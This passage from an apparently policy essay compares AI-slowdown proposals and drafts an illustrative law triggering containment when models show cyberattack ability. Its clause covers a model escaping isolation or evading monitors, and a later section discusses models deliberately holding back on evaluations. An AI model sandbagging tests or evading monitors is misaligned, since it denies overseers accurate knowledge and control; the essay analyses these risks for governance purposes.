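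Companies could also change their measured loss by dividing text into different tokens. If a model has a loss of 0.69 with tokens that average 4 bytes, an equally good model with tokens that average 4.4 bytes would have a loss of about 0.76, because each token contains more to predict. The second company would appear to be well clear of a limit at 0.7. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested measuring the loss per byte, which removes this loophole. Microsoft has published a loss of 0.819 for one of its own models on OpenAI's test set. That comparison was possible because Microsoft used the same tokens and OpenAI gave it access to the data, which came from OpenAI's internal code.

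A harmonised threshold would prevent each company from choosing the definition that suits it, but it would not affect them all at the same time. A limit at 0.7 would stop OpenAI while Microsoft could still catch up. Companies may therefore agree on the measure and then argue over where to set the limit, as the countries that fish mackerel argued over their shares of the catch.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, adds that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first test would be whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI says the standards will need some judgement, but names nobody to exercise it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar gap in an earlier OpenAI proposal, which gave far more detail on how federal law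 would displace state law than on how anyone would measure risk or choose assessors.

Amodei's proposals of the same day, described in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), rely on legislation. Developers would assess risks before starting to train a new frontier model, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government bodies or approved outsiders would test models and audit developers. Authorities could block the training or release of a model that lacked the safeguards its capabilities required. Developers would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.

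Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security research if it judges the model safe enough. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly short. He supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations of models to reach a much higher level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to between 12 and 18 months. These totals are upper limits on the delay, since researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

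The table applies the five questions from the section on judging triggers.

| Proposal | Early | Outside finding | Small loss | Binding | Visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's perplexity limits | Yes, for pretraining | Not specified | No | No | Only for companies that publish |
| Amodei's safety standards | Yes | Yes | No | If enacted | Depends on what the agency publishes |
| Amodei's 60–90 day wait | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | If enacted | Mainly to embedded evaluators |
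| Anthropic's 14-day trial | Yes | No | Probably | No | Mainly to embedded evaluators |

Amodei's plan does better on outside findings, legal force and whether those who want an override need someone else's consent, but Congress would have to pass it. Anthropic can end its own trial at any time, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic says in its share prospectus that Amodei's call for slower progress does not describe the company's own timelines. Under Amodei's plan, federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, so companies seeking an exemption might have to persuade several legislatures. OpenAI's measure could still serve as an early indicator within such a law.

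### A worked clause

The statutory clause below covers cyberattacks, where testers can easily check whether an attempt succeeded. A full test for biological weapons would be too dangerous, so a clause on them would have to rely more on early indicators. The ability this clause covers is close to OpenAI's Critical standard. "Evaluator" means an outside body that a government agency appoints and funds through a levy on developers. The law would cover only the largest developers, which Anthropic (2026) proposes to identify by their revenue and spending. All the numbers are illustrative.

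1. Early indicator: The developer must notify the evaluator before any training run that it expects to reduce loss per byte by 3 per cent or more compared with its best assessed model. It must also do so if a model in development breaks into one in ten of the evaluator's practice networks without human help.
2. Late indicator: A model crosses the threshold unless it fails all of 300 independent attempts to find and exploit an unknown flaw in well-protected software.
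3. Determination: The evaluator tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, and rules within 30 days of receiving it. The developer must give the evaluator access to the model, its training records and the staff who built it.
4. Response:
   - Step 1, after the early indicator: within 30 days the developer must have an isolated computing system, monitoring and protection against theft ready for use.
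   - Step 2, after the late indicator: the developer may use the model only on that system, for safety and defensive work, and may share it only with testers whom the agency approves. Step 2 ends when the evaluator certifies that the safeguards are adequate for release.
   - Step 3, if the model escapes the system or evades its monitors: the developer must stop training and running it until the evaluator certifies a repair.
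5. Exception: The agency may allow wider use for up to 30 days if the operator of an essential service needs the model to stop an attack already under way. A rival's release is not a ground for an exception.
6. Default: A new model that has met the early indicator stays at step 2 until the evaluator rules. If the evaluator misses its deadline, the agency must appoint another within 14 days.
7. Publication: The evaluator must publish its ruling, its reasons and the step in force within seven days, but must withhold details that would help an attacker.
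8. Expiry: The numbers in the first two paragraphs lapse after 12 months. Until the agency sets new ones, every new model that is more capable than those already assessed stays at step 2.

The expiry provision gives developers a reason to want the numbers updated, just as the fallback quota that the tuna commission set itself in 2009 created a reason to update. The early indicators complement each other, since progress after pretraining does not lower the loss but should show up on the practice networks.

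The late indicator is deliberately sensitive. A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time would fail all 300 attempts, and so avoid the restrictions, in only about one test in 400. This sensitivity also produces more false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 0.1 per cent has a 26 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Whether that is acceptable depends on how burdensome step 2 is, and step 2 leaves the developer's older models on sale.

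### Three pressures on the clause

A rival might release a similar model first. If the rival sells in the same country, the law can apply the same test to it, which addresses OpenAI's complaint that it paused in September without knowing whether other developers were following comparable standards. A foreign rival is harder to deal with. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. On those figures, American developers could delay a release by two or three months without losing their lead, and holding back releases would give Chinese companies less to learn from. These are one analyst's estimates, but they weaken the argument that any delay hands the lead to China.

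If the rival publishes its model for anyone to copy, attackers have the ability anyway and step 2 prevents less harm. If it prevents only a fifth as much, the probability needed to justify it under the cost-loss rule rises fivefold, say from 1 to 5 per cent. Once the evaluator has tested the rival's model, the agency should reconsider the numbers for every developer at once. Letting the affected company make that judgement would recreate the escape clause in OpenAI's framework.

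A disputed evaluation is easier to handle. A developer will say that a single success in 300 attempts was a fluke, and it will sometimes be right, because the false-alarm rate is 26 per cent. A second evaluator could repeat the test on new targets while the restrictions stay in place, so the developer would gain nothing by prolonging the argument. A dispute is harder to settle when the model fails every attempt but may be holding back. If suspicion alone were enough to restrict a model, no model could ever pass, so the evaluator should have to produce evidence, such as a sharp improvement after brief extra training on similar tasks, or written reasoning in which the model discusses the test.

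The most dangerous pressure is cost. A quarter's revenue is about 25 per cent of a year's, far more than the largest fines under the present EU and Californian laws, so a company would lose much less by ignoring step 2 and paying the fine than by complying. The agency therefore needs the power to block a release directly. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for government to be able to block or deter dangerous deployments.

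That power could stop the company, but the legislature could still override it. An American developer facing such a loss would warn Congress about jobs, investors and China, and might win an exemption in a funding bill, as others have. The clause can reduce the loss by requiring developers to prepare early and letting them keep selling older models. Developers that have already delayed their models would also have a reason to oppose an exemption for a competitor. If all developers wanted an exemption at once, the clause would probably not survive.

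### Whether slow fields are a fair guide

One objection is that lessons from fisheries and budgets may give false confidence about AI, because both change slowly and are well measured. Scientists have decades of data on cod and know roughly how the fish breed, whereas AI developers often learn what a model can do only after building it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear where as OpenAI's loss fell. A fishing ministry that overrides its rule can also learn from the result, but an AI developer that does the same may not get a second chance.

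The objection is right that no threshold or false-alarm rate from another field can be copied into a rule for AI. The clause's figures of 300 attempts and 3 per cent are guesses that need testing. The objection is weaker on how people behave when a trigger is about to work against their interests, which is what most of the design advice concerns. Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before it had to meet it, a similar pattern to the Baltic herring quotas. The earlier cases were also not all slow and well measured, since the run on Silicon Valley Bank was fast and northern cod stocks were poorly measured.

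The reply cannot account for a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for. Pachocki says that OpenAI may not be testing today for the next such abilities. A trigger for cyberattacks, however well drafted, will not fire for a different danger. General limits on pretraining and waiting periods for every major new model offer some protection, because they don't depend on naming the hazard first. People who think the most likely danger is an unforeseen one tend to want a complete stop. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". That ban would also need a test of when a model had become that powerful.
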